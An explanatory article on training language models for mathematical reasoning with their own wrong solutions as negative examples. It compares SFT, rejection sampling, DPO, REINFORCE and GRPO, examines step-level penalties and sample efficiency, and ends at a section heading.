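# Learning from a language model's own wrong solutions: negative gradients and sample efficiency in reasoning training

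## Right and wrong solutions as training data

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then usually train it again for particular kinds of work. For mathematics and programming, they commonly give the model problems with known answers, check its attempts, and train it on the results. These attempts are self-generated, which means they come from the model being trained or a recent version of it, rather than from a stronger model. Many attempts are wrong, and developers can discard those and train the model to imitate the rest, or do this and also train it to make the wrong ones less likely. Researchers disagree about how much this penalty helps and how much of a wrong attempt it should cover.

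### One problem, eight solutions

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a primary-school problem. Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 more and gives 1 to a friend, and the model must work out how many remain. Suppose the model writes eight different solutions, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. Each is a reasoning trace, the written steps that come before a final answer. One is "3 + 2 = 5, 5 − 1 = 4" and another is "3 + 2 = 5, 5 + 1 = 6". Two of the eight end in the correct answer, 4, and six end in other numbers, so the solve rate is 2/8.

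A verifier then marks each solution as positive or negative. In mathematics, this is a program that compares the final answer with the known one. In code, it runs tests. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed them all. Because the mark applies to the whole solution, a negative solution can contain correct steps and a positive one incorrect steps, as Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. For example, the first line of the failed apple solution above is correct. And if the second accepted solution misread the 3 as a 2 and then forgot the friend, it would still pass, because it would reach 2 + 2 = 4. A wrong or irrelevant step in an accepted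 solution is called a spurious step.

The same eight samples also serve for measuring the model. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is right. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n samples, at least k of them, counting the c right ones, and averaging over problems the quantity

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With n = 8 sampled solutions, of which c = 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k at large k depends more on how varied the solutions are, since a model that writes the same wrong solution every time does no better with more tries.

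### What each method does with the six failures

Training now adjusts the model's parameters θ. Write x for the problem, y for a solution and π(y | x) for the probability that the model assigns to the whole solution, which is the product of its token probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given solutions by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

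SFT contains no place for a wrong solution. Anything in the data set becomes more probable, errors included. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) therefore puts a filter in front of the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is right}]\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The indicator is 1 for the two solutions that end in 4 and 0 for the other six, which drop out.

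Early self-training discarded wrong solutions because it trained by imitation, and imitating a failure makes it more likely. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a 6-billion-parameter model write out reasoning for a set of questions, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the cycle. They assumed that reasoning which leads to a right answer is better than reasoning which does not. The cycle stalled because problems the model never solved gave no training signal. For these problems, they gave the model the right answer as a hint, let it reason towards that answer, and trained on the result with the hint removed. This added correct solutions to the training data but still left the failed attempts unused. The method reached 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.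 Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used a simpler method called RFT. They sampled 100 solutions per problem, removed wrong answers and near-duplicates, and fine-tuned once. This raised LLaMA-7B's score on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, from 35.9% to 41.7%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps failures and pairs them with successes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human preferences between two responses, but a verifier can supply the pairs just as well. With y⁺ the right solution, y⁻ the wrong one, π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model, σ the logistic function and β a positive constant, the loss is

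$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising the loss raises the probability of "5 − 1 = 4" relative to that of "5 + 1 = 6". Only the difference matters, so the loss can fall even when both solutions become less probable, as long as the wrong one drops more.

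REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning, needs no pairs. It samples from the current model and follows

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{REINFORCE}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the reward r is +1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one. The six failures now get pushed down one by one. If the reward for failure is 0 instead, they vanish again, and Zelikman and colleagues noted that their filter amounts to an approximation of exactly that case.

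Scoring wrong solutions −1 instead of 0 does not, in theory, change the goal of training. The probabilities of all possible solutions add up to one, so raising the total for the right ones lowers the total for the wrong ones. Averaged over unlimited fresh samples, the update from successes alone and the update from failures alone point in the same direction. They differ in practice because training uses only a handful of solutions per problem and often takes several steps on each batch. Any benefit from penalising failures must therefore come from its effect when samples are limited, which is why so much of the debate concerns efficiency.

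GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores each solution against the others for the same problem. For a group of G solutions, and leaving out two terms that limit how far the model moves, its update is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{GRPO}} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\right],\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

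Here |y_i| is the solution's length in tokens and A_i is its advantage, or how much better it did than its group. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) shows that with a solve rate p, right solutions get an advantage of +√((1−p)/p) and wrong ones get −√(p/(1−p)). In the apples example, where two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six were right, the two wrong ones would each get about −1.73. GRPO thus penalises a rare mistake on an easy problem much more heavily than a common mistake on a difficult one. A group that is all right or all wrong provides no training signal, since no solution differs from the mean. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so the correct line "3 + 2 = 5" gets the same −0.58 as the wrong line after it.

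### A push with no resting point

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes all of these methods as one update in which each token's log-probability gradient is multiplied by a weight. In SFT the weight is always 1. In RFT it is 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. DPO, REINFORCE and GRPO give the tokens of a wrong solution a negative weight, which produces the negative gradient. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as in effect the ordinary imitation update with the sign of the learning rate reversed.

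Imitation slows down as it succeeds, but reversing the sign of its update makes the update stronger as the token becomes rarer. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. When training raises the log-probability of a token that currently has probability π, the gradient on that token's logit is 1 − π, which falls from 0.5 at π = 0.5 to 0.01 at π = 0.99. With the sign reversed, the gradient is −(1 − π). If the model gives "+" a probability of 0.5 after "5", the first penalty has strength 0.5. Once the probability has dropped to 0.01, the same penalty has strength 0.99, although there is hardly any probability left to remove.

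Imitating a correct solution minimises −log π, which cannot go below zero. Training against a wrong one minimises log π, which has no lower bound. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this and describes the gradients as exploding, because the derivative with respect to π goes to infinity as π goes to zero. "Exploding" is less accurate for the logits, since the gradient with respect to each logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, as *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. There the damage comes from repetition. The same paper proves that repeated positive updates on one stored sample become weaker, while repeated negative updates never do.

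They also work out where a model trained on both positives and negatives settles. With positives only, it settles at the frequencies in the data. Suppose "−" follows "5" 80% of the time in the accepted solutions and 50% of the time in the rejected ones. If the negatives carry a quarter of the positives' total weight, the model settles at 90% rather than the 80% it would reach by imitation alone. At half the weight, the formula gives 110%, which is impossible, so the model keeps drifting. Once the negatives outweigh the positives, no data can produce a stable resting point. These results assume a fixed set of samples reused without limit, a harsher condition than most training runs impose.

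Practical methods therefore limit the negative gradient, and one way to do this is to change the loss. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives that the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − π), pushes down the penalised token's logit with a strength equal to the token's probability, π. Liu and colleagues penalise π itself instead of log π. The pushes on a single token's logit compare as follows.

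| Current probability of the token | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.90 | +0.99 |
| Imitation with the sign reversed | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Unlikelihood loss | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Penalty on the probability itself | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

DPO's gradient includes a factor that weakens the update as the model separates the pair. The factor starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 when the expression inside σ reaches 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. REINFORCE and GRPO instead rely on fresh sampling to limit the penalty. A token with probability 0.01 appears in about one sample in a hundred, so its penalty is strong but rarely applied, and Zhu and colleagues observe that updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. This works only when the samples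 are on-policy, meaning drawn from the current model. Off-policy samples come from an older or different model, and training keeps penalizing them however unlikely they become under the current one. Where the removed probability goes depends on what the model already favoured.

### Efficient per what

Papers in this field report gains in "sample efficiency" but measure it in different units. Setlur and colleagues count training problems. In their RFT runs they sampled 100 solutions for each problem and kept at most four, but counted the problem once. Their main result, an eight-fold gain from penalising selected steps, also refers to the number of problems. This unit is sensible when problems are scarce or, as in their case, when a larger commercial model has to write them, but it leaves out the compute used for sampling.

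RFT looks wasteful per sampled solution. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, LLaMA-7B wrote 100 solutions for each problem. On average, 53 were right, and those 53 contained only about five distinct sequences of equations. A single sample already yielded 1.17, so a hundred times the sampling produced between four and five times the variety. RFT also discards the wrong solutions, which make up a smaller share of the samples when the model is already better at its training problems. Liu and colleagues drew 32,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one set of competition and school problems, and 65% were wrong. On the easier MATH set the figure was 34%, and for the stronger Qwen3-1.7B on MATH it was 15%.

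The ranking of methods can reverse when they are compared per token trained on. RFT samples many solutions but trains on few of them, and Yuan and colleagues found that keeping duplicates gave similar accuracy but took much more training time. Zhu and colleagues sample 8,192 solutions per batch, and their penalty-only method updates only on the wrong ones. If three quarters of a batch is right, GRPO trains on roughly four times as many solutions per step as the penalty-only method, a difference that a comparison at equal numbers of steps doesn't account for.

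Efficiency is best measured per unit of compute, but compute is also the hardest measure to compare across papers. It includes sampling, marking, the updates themselves, any extra model held in memory, such as DPO's frozen reference, and the search for the faulty step. Marking a whole solution with a verifier takes very little compute, but finding the line where the solution to the apple problem went wrong means sampling continuations from several points and counting how many still reach 4. A method can therefore need far fewer problems than RFT and still use more compute. The comparison also depends on how improvement is measured, because a method that improves pass@1 may not improve pass@64.

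### The positions

Setlur and colleagues argue that failures are worth training on when the training penalises the step that went wrong, and that contrasting whole right and wrong solutions in standard DPO gains little. Zhu and colleagues penalise the entire failed solution, train on no successes, and report results that often match full reinforcement learning. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues find that training on successes alone comes surprisingly close to GRPO and that some failures do harm. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) presents failed solutions that are partly correct and treats penalising all of such a solution as suboptimal, which supports sparing the correct parts. These papers disagree about which part of a failed solution is useful, and about whether the gains come from the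 penalty or from something that accompanies it, such as the choice of problems or the variety that the model retains. Their conclusions also depend on whether a failure sampled from an older model is still worth penalising. Nearly all of the evidence comes from tasks with an answer checker, so it is unclear how well these findings hold when solutions are judged by a language model or learned scoring model that has no known correct answer to check against and will sometimes reject good work.

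## The case for penalising the step that went wrong

The eight-fold claim comes from Setlur and colleagues, who measured how much each additional mathematics problem helps under different training methods. They drew problems at random from the training sets of GSM8K and the harder, competition-style MATH, which contain about 7,500 problems each. They showed each problem to GPT-4-turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked for a similar new problem, then a worked solution. GPT-4-turbo supplied about five sixths of the data. After lightly filtering out duplicates and badly formatted answers, they assumed the remaining answers were correct and used them as the verifier's answer key. If an answer in the key is wrong, a correct solution is treated as a negative, and they warn that large models' errors could matter more on harder problems. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B, two open models with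 seven billion parameters each, on growing sets of these problems and tested them on the original GSM8K and MATH test sets.

### Eight-fold in problems

SFT on the large models' solutions improved slowly. With D synthetic problems, the test error fell roughly as

$$\text{error}\propto D^{-0.15}\ \text{on GSM8K},\qquad \text{error}\propto D^{-0.05}\ \text{on MATH}.$$

At those rates, doubling the number of problems removes about 10% of the error on GSM8K and a little over 3% on MATH.

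RFT on the small model's own correct solutions performed as well as SFT on about twice as many problems. This may seem surprising, since the SFT solutions came from GPT-4-turbo and Gemini, which are much stronger models. Setlur and colleagues argue that self-generated solutions are easier to fit. The pretrained model already gave them a higher probability than the large models' solutions, and earlier research had found that models tend to memorise text very unlike their own, which generalises poorly. RFT also used several solutions per problem, while SFT used one. With only one self-generated solution per problem, RFT still beat SFT by more than one percentage point, so variety alone does not explain the gain.

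Per-step DPO, which learns from failures, matched SFT on about eight times as many problems. The reduction in test error is smaller than eight-fold. If the whole error follows the fitted power law, training on eight times as many problems multiplies it by 0.73 on GSM8K and by 0.90 on MATH. An SFT model with an error of 30% on GSM8K would drop to about 22%, and one with an error of 60% on MATH would drop to about 54%. RFT already provides a factor of two in problems without penalising anything, so learning from failures adds a factor of about four. That would give a relative reduction in error of 19% on GSM8K and 7% on MATH.

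### Finding the faulty step

A verifier checks only where a solution ends up. To value a step in the middle, Setlur and colleagues stop the solution just after it, have a model finish it, and check the result. The expected score is the step's Q-value:

$$Q_i=\mathbb{E}_{\,y_{i+1:L}\,\sim\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{1:i})}\big[r(x,y_{1:L})\big].$$

The first i steps stay fixed, a policy π̃ writes the rest, and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to the chance of success:

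$$A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}.$$

They chose a "best-of-5" policy as π̃. It samples five continuations from the SFT model and succeeds if any of them is right. If a single try succeeds with probability q, best-of-5 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁵, so a single-try rate of 0.2 becomes 0.67.

Suppose a box holds 12 pencils at 50 cents each, and Sam buys three boxes at a 10% discount. The right answer is 16.20 dollars. A weak model writes four steps: "12 × 3 = 36 pencils", "36 × 0.50 = 18 dollars", "18 + 1.80 = 19.80 dollars" and "Sam pays 19.80 dollars". If the Q-values of these steps are 0.60, 0.62, 0 and 0, step 2 has an advantage of +0.02 and step 3, which adds the discount instead of subtracting it, has an advantage of −0.62. Step 4 is also wrong, but its advantage is zero because step 3 had already reduced the chance of success to zero. The algorithm cuts the solution after step 3, the first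 step with the lowest Q-value, and discards step 4. It stores steps 1 to 3 as the rejected half of a DPO pair, with a complete right solution to the same problem as the preferred half. Setlur and colleagues did this for eight failed solutions per problem.

Estimating values as precisely as 0.60 and 0.62 would take many groups of five continuations. In their runs, they drew one group per step, so every estimate was either 1 or 0. A sound step with a true value of 0.60 would get an estimate of 0 in 40% of cases. In the pencil example, the cut would fall on step 1 in 40% of cases, on step 2 in 23%, and on the faulty step in only 37%. This mistake becomes rare with a more capable model. If a single continuation succeeds 60% of the time, all five fail only 1% of the time.

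They chose best-of-5 partly because it lowers the variance of the estimate, since most steps then have values close to 1. But the variance falls only if a single continuation succeeds more than about a quarter of the time. At a single-try success rate of 0.5, the variance of one reading falls from 0.25 to 0.03, but at 0.2 it rises from 0.16 to 0.22. Using more continuations per group also makes it more likely that one lucky success will give a bad step a score of 1. Their theoretical lower bound on the method's benefit includes a deduction for such overestimates.

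In a fuller version of the algorithm, Setlur and colleagues also truncate correct solutions. They sample solutions that the verifier accepts, estimate the value of each step, and look for the first step whose value is low relative to the others. The solution up to that point becomes another rejected example, again paired with a complete correct solution. This is meant to catch spurious steps, which are missed when only the final answer is checked. The relative threshold matters because even a flawless solution has a lowest-valued step, and always cutting there would penalise good steps. On MATH, adding these pairs reduced the test error at every training set size.

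### The equivalence theorem

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on a certain kind of step pair has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. Both solutions in such a pair begin with the same steps, sampled from the SFT model. Two candidate next steps follow, and the label prefers candidate a to candidate b with probability σ(A_a − A_b). The policy that DPO reaches on these pairs, given unlimited data, also maximises

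$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\exp(A_i/\beta)\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{1:i-1})\right].$$

This is imitation of the model's own samples, with a weight on each step that grows with its advantage.

The proof starts from a known property of DPO. If preferences between responses follow a reward r through the logistic function, the optimum multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Setlur and colleagues substitute a single step for the response and its advantage for the reward, which gives

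$$\pi^*(y_i\mid x,y_{1:i-1})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_i\mid x,y_{1:i-1})\,\exp(A_i/\beta).$$

Weighted imitation has the same solution, because maximising a weighted sum of log-probabilities makes each step's probability proportional to its frequency times its weight.

The weights exp(A/β) are always positive, so no term in this objective directly lowers the probability of a faulty step. With β = 0.3, the value used for GSM8K, the faulty pencil step gets a weight of exp(−0.62/0.3), or 0.13. Suppose the model writes that step 40% of the time and otherwise writes a sound one with a Q-value of 0.82. The sound step has an advantage of 0.20 and a weight of 1.95. At the optimum, the probability of the faulty step falls from 40% to about 4%, entirely because the sound step gets 15 times the weight. "Unlearning" in the theorem is therefore relative, and with enough samples a model could reach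 this optimum without any negative gradient. With few samples, however, the faulty step may be the only one sampled after a given opening. Weighted imitation then makes it more likely, while DPO makes it less likely if it is paired with a correct solution.

The practical pairs also lack the shared opening that the theorem requires. DPO compares the two solutions, so identical openings cancel and only the steps that differ receive a gradient. But the printed algorithm pairs a complete right solution with a truncated failure, and these usually begin differently. DPO then lowers the probability of "12 × 3 = 36 pencils" and "36 × 0.50 = 18 dollars" along with that of the mistake, and truncation protects only the steps after it. The labels differ too. Q-values lie between 0 and 1, so in the theorem a perfect step is preferred to a hopeless one at most 73% of the time, whereas the practical algorithm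 always prefers the right solution. Setlur and colleagues came closest to the theorem's pairs on a small artificial graph task. The theorem gives good reason to compare steps after a shared opening, but it explains the eight-fold result only if the mathematics runs used pairs closer to the theorem's than the printed algorithm describes. They may have, because Setlur and colleagues also report that the data came from an earlier procedure in which the pairs do share an opening.

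### Arbitrary pairs

Setlur and colleagues also tried standard DPO, arbitrarily pairing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. It did not improve on the SFT model, and it did worse with more synthetic problems. Tuning β helped but did not fully prevent the decline. Choosing pairs that differed as much as possible, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, worked somewhat better but still fell short of per-step DPO.

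They attribute the failure to misplaced credit. Given an arbitrary pair of right and wrong solutions, standard DPO rewards every step of the right one and penalises every step of the wrong one, whatever each step contributed. If the right solution opens with a pointless remark and the wrong one does not, DPO makes the remark more likely. Measurements of the trained models fit this explanation. Per-step DPO raised the average Q-value at every step, while standard DPO raised it only at irrelevant steps.

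The result applies to DPO on a fixed set of pairs. GRPO also gives every step of a failed solution the same penalty, but it keeps drawing new samples and compares several per problem. The failure of arbitrary pairs in DPO is therefore weak evidence about how GRPO would perform.

### Self-Explore

The earlier procedure, *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), collects wrong solutions from an SFT model and has a second model, trained with RFT, write four continuations from each step. The first step from which all four fail is the "first pit". *Self-Explore* drops solutions with no such step. The rule of Setlur and colleagues is almost the same when it uses one group of five continuations per step.

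Hwang and colleagues build their pairs differently, however. They add the steps before the pit to the problem statement, so that training treats them as given. The rejected half is the pit alone, and the preferred half is a complete, correct continuation from the same point. They argue that steps before the pit should not be penalised and that steps after it may be sound reasoning from a wrong number. On the pencil problem, the three kinds of DPO penalise the following steps.

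| Step in the failed solution | Q-value | Whole-solution DPO | Algorithm printed by Setlur and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 pencils | 0.60 | penalised | penalised | spared |
| 36 × 0.50 = 18 dollars | 0.62 | penalised | penalised | spared |
| 18 + 1.80 = 19.80 dollars | 0 | penalised | penalised | penalised |
| Sam pays 19.80 dollars | 0 | penalised | spared | spared |

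Across Mistral-7B, Llemma-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, Self-Explore beat SFT by an average of 11.57 percentage points on GSM8K and 2.89 on MATH. Those gains include the benefit of RFT. To isolate the effect of the pairs, Hwang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on four kinds of preference data.

| Rejected half | Preferred half | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole wrong solution | Whole right solution | 74.83% | 34.92% |
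| First pit only | Complete right continuation | 78.47% | 37.68% |
| First pit only | One right step | 75.74% | 35.76% |
| First pit and all later steps | Complete right continuation | 75.89% | 36.82% |

Leaving the later steps unpenalised added 2.58 points on GSM8K and 0.86 on MATH, which supports the argument for a narrow penalty. But pairs that set one wrong step against one right step, the closest to those in the theorem, kept only a quarter to a third of the best pairs' advantage over whole-solution pairs. The best pairs reject a single wrong step but prefer a full right continuation, and most of their gain depended on also training the model on that continuation.

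Whole-solution DPO also did better here than in the experiments of Setlur and colleagues. On a reduced set of 5,800 pairs for GSM8K, it brought Mistral-7B to 66.64%, against 63.68% for RFT and 68.46% for Self-Explore. It therefore achieved more than half of Self-Explore's improvement over RFT without locating the faulty step. As precautions, Hwang and colleagues chose whole-solution pairs that differed as much as possible and removed the concluding sentence from every rejected solution. When that sentence was left in, the model learned to end its solutions with random answers that contradicted its reasoning. Wrong final statements may therefore cause some of the damage from arbitrary pairing, and cutting off a rejected solution at the faulty step also removes its final statement.

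The exact position of the cut had little effect on accuracy. Hwang and colleagues increased the number of continuations per step from 4 to 32 for Mistral-7B, which made them less likely to label a step wrong when success from it was unlikely but possible. On MATH, the average position of the first step labelled wrong moved from 1.86 to 3.13, but accuracy only changed from 17.48% to 17.10%. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed between 69.9% and 71%. They suggest that a step can be technically correct and still be worth avoiding if the model usually goes wrong after it. It may also be that a rough location is good enough on short solutions. When GPT-4 found the error and wrote the correction in the reduced GSM8K set, accuracy rose only from 68.46% to 69.14%, so the model's own labels were nearly as useful as those of a much stronger model.

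Self-Explore also reduced variety. When Hwang and colleagues sampled up to 100 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-Math-7B models, those trained with SFT and RFT caught up with or overtook the Self-Explore model on pass@k as k grew. Setlur and colleagues found that per-step DPO kept improving pass@5, but the two results are compatible because five tries are too few to show a loss of rare solutions.

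### The cost of step labels

Labelling eight failures per problem, with four steps each and five continuations per step, takes 160 continuations per problem, which a count of problems leaves out. These continuations are shorter than full solutions, though. If all steps are equally long, labelling a solution of L steps with K continuations per step requires about as much text as K(L − 1)/2 full solutions. For four steps and five continuations, labelling adds the equivalent of 7.5 full solutions per failure, or 60 per problem, which is fewer than the 100 solutions per problem that Setlur and colleagues sampled for RFT.

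The GPU-hours that Hwang and colleagues report for Mistral-7B also support this. Searching for pits took 2.7 of the 41.2 hours, less than half the time spent generating solutions for RFT, while DPO training took 20 hours. For short school problems, then, producing step labels takes little compute relative to the training that uses them.

Whether the saving in problems is worth the extra computing depends on how much each problem costs. Setlur and colleagues spent about 3,000 dollars on OpenAI credits to generate their data. They estimate that replicating all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on H100 clusters with eight GPUs. Even at one dollar per GPU-hour, the computing would cost more than the problems did. That estimate covers every method they tested, not just the labelling, but it shows that problems were a minor expense in this study. An eight-fold saving is worth much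 more when specialists have to write each problem.

Labelling a failure takes much more compute when the solution is long, because the amount grows with the number of steps as well as with the length of the text. At 100 steps, the same formula gives almost 250 full solutions for every failure labelled.

### Tests since 2024

Later studies have tested step-level penalties in newer kinds of training, mostly with a fixed number of problems. They provide evidence on whether locating the error helps, but they do not re-measure the factor of eight.

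*VinePPO* (2024) uses step values in on-policy reinforcement learning. PPO, a policy-gradient method older than GRPO, normally trains a separate value network to predict the chance of success from each point in a solution. These networks rank candidate steps barely better than chance. VinePPO instead estimates the chance of success by sampling continuations from the current model, and it outperformed PPO across several mathematics tasks. Its updates directly reduce the probability of steps with a negative advantage, unlike the theorem's weighted imitation.

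Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the same method on finding paths through graphs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When the model started with a success rate of about 20%, step values let it learn in fewer iterations than a variant of GRPO. But each iteration took about five times as long, so step values would save time overall only if they cut the number of iterations to less than a fifth. On a version that the model never solved, step values gave no signal, because when every continuation fails, every Q-value and every advantage is zero. Having a stronger model write the continuations produced non-zero advantages for half or more of the steps, but training still failed, and the model often ended up repeating characters or words.

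*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the shared-opening idea. The model reads one of its own failed solutions, identifies the first wrong step and returns to the point just before it. It then samples a group of new continuations. Training compares their results and applies the gradient only to the new text, not to the opening. The method beat GRPO on a suite of ten benchmarks covering mathematics, science, strategy and common sense, and it learned two to three times as fast on a programming benchmark.

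The extra continuations alone could explain such a gain, so the more informative comparison is with a control that uses the same kind of group but returns to a random step instead of looking for the error. This control lost too, by a similar factor on the programming benchmark. Samanta and colleagues also prove that if only a fraction p of the points in the model's solutions offer a clearly better next step, restarting from those points alone cuts the samples needed by a factor of 1/p² and raises the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor of 1/p. With p = 0.2, those factors are 25 and 5. The proof assumes a perfect test for such points, which the model's own judgement only approximates. Restarts from error-free openings led to a right answer nearly twice as often as restarts from openings that still contained an error.

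A separate scoring model can also locate the error, without the continuations. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, used one to find the first wrong step in each failed rollout, then rewarded the text before it and penalised what followed. Average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.7% with GRPO to 35.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 36.6% to 38.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.9% to 44.8% for Qwen3-4B. Each training step took about 1.1 times as long. They also tested a method that converts the position of the first error into a single score for the whole solution. Its accuracies were 32.4%, 35.0% and 43.1%, below GRPO on two of the three models. Locating the error therefore helped reliably only when the training signal changed at that point. The first method also rewards the correct steps before the error, so its gains of 1.4 to 1.9 points are not due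 to the penalty alone.

Locating errors should matter more in longer solutions, because a uniform penalty then falls on more correct steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes equal credit for every token as crude but workable for shorter solutions and increasingly uninformative for agents that take dozens of actions. For agents that operate websites, *What Broke & Why* (2026) cites an estimate that building DPO pairs from whole runs instead of single steps lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. The figure is second-hand, and an agent's run differs from a written solution because returning to an earlier step requires restoring the website as well as the text.

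Penalising a wrong step also does not specify what the model should write instead. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) still applies DPO to steps, but the preferred half of each pair flags the error and then gives a corrected step. *InT* (2026), by Yang, Bai and colleagues, drops the explicit penalty in the stage that corrects errors. The team, which includes Amrith Setlur and Aviral Kumar, two of the researchers behind the eight-fold result, argues that branching from every step takes too much compute to be practical on long solutions, and that penalising a bad step does not ensure that the model replaces it with a better one.

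Their measurements on hard problems support the second objection. They took 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and had the model compare its failed solutions with a reference solution to find the first error. Continuing from just before the error led to a right answer in 0.0726% of attempts, compared with 0.0713% from just after it. These errors therefore have an advantage close to zero, because the model had almost no chance of success before making them. When the model replaced the wrong step with a correction based on the reference solution, the success rate rose to 1.56%. Penalising the faulty step works when the model can already write a better one often enough for it to appear during sampling.

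## How failures help a model unlearn faulty steps

Training on correct solutions also teaches the model the spurious steps they contain. Setlur and colleagues argue that this is why adding more correct solutions eventually stops helping, and that a model's failures contain the information needed to correct the problem.

### A needless step in a right answer

One of their examples comes from GSM8K. Betty has half the money she needs for a 100-dollar wallet. Her parents give her 15 dollars, and her grandparents give her twice that. How much more does she need? The SFT model's solution, slightly condensed, follows.

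1. The grandparents gave 2 × 15 = 30 dollars.
2. Betty received 30 + 15 = 45 dollars.
3. The total amount Betty needs is 100 × 2 = 200 dollars.
4. Betty needs 100 / 2 = 50 dollars.
5. She still needs 50 − 45 = 5 dollars.

Step 3 is false, and nothing after it uses the 200. The final answer is right, so the solution counts as a positive.

SFT and RFT raise the probability of each step given the problem and all earlier steps. For step 4, "100 / 2 = 50", they maximise log π(y₄ | x, y₁, y₂, y₃), where y₃ is "100 × 2 = 200". The model can therefore learn that the doubling leads to the halving. Imitation learning researchers call this causal confusion, where a learner copies an expert's action but attributes it to something that merely happened beforehand. Training also raises the probability of step 3, so on a new problem the model may write a similar doubling and then continue with the wrong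 number.

Sampling more solutions does not filter these steps out. Setlur and colleagues used a fixed set of 8,000 or 16,000 problems and increased the number of correct self-generated solutions from 10,000 to 50,000. Test error levelled off on MATH and eventually rose on GSM8K. Spurious steps would explain this, but so would overfitting to many similar solutions of the same problems.

### Planting bad steps

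Setlur and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding spurious steps on purpose. They took steps from the SFT model's failed solutions, choosing those after which most continuations went wrong, and inserted them at random points in the correct solutions used for RFT. The final answers stayed correct. In one resulting solution, Carl takes 12 marbles out of a jar and loses 6, takes out 10 more, and gets 25 from his mother. The solution correctly calculates that he has 6 + 10 = 16 before his mother gives him any. It then adds 12 again to get 28, but never uses the 28 and finishes with the correct answer, 16 + 25 = 41.

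RFT on this data produced a worse model than the SFT model it started from, and the new model often wrote more steps of this kind. Per-step DPO, using negatives sampled from the damaged model, then raised accuracy by more than six percentage points. Spurious steps can therefore damage a model even when every answer is right. The planted steps were unusually harmful and probably more numerous than natural ones, so the experiment does not measure how much damage spurious steps do in ordinary RFT data.

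### Why a low advantage exposes the step

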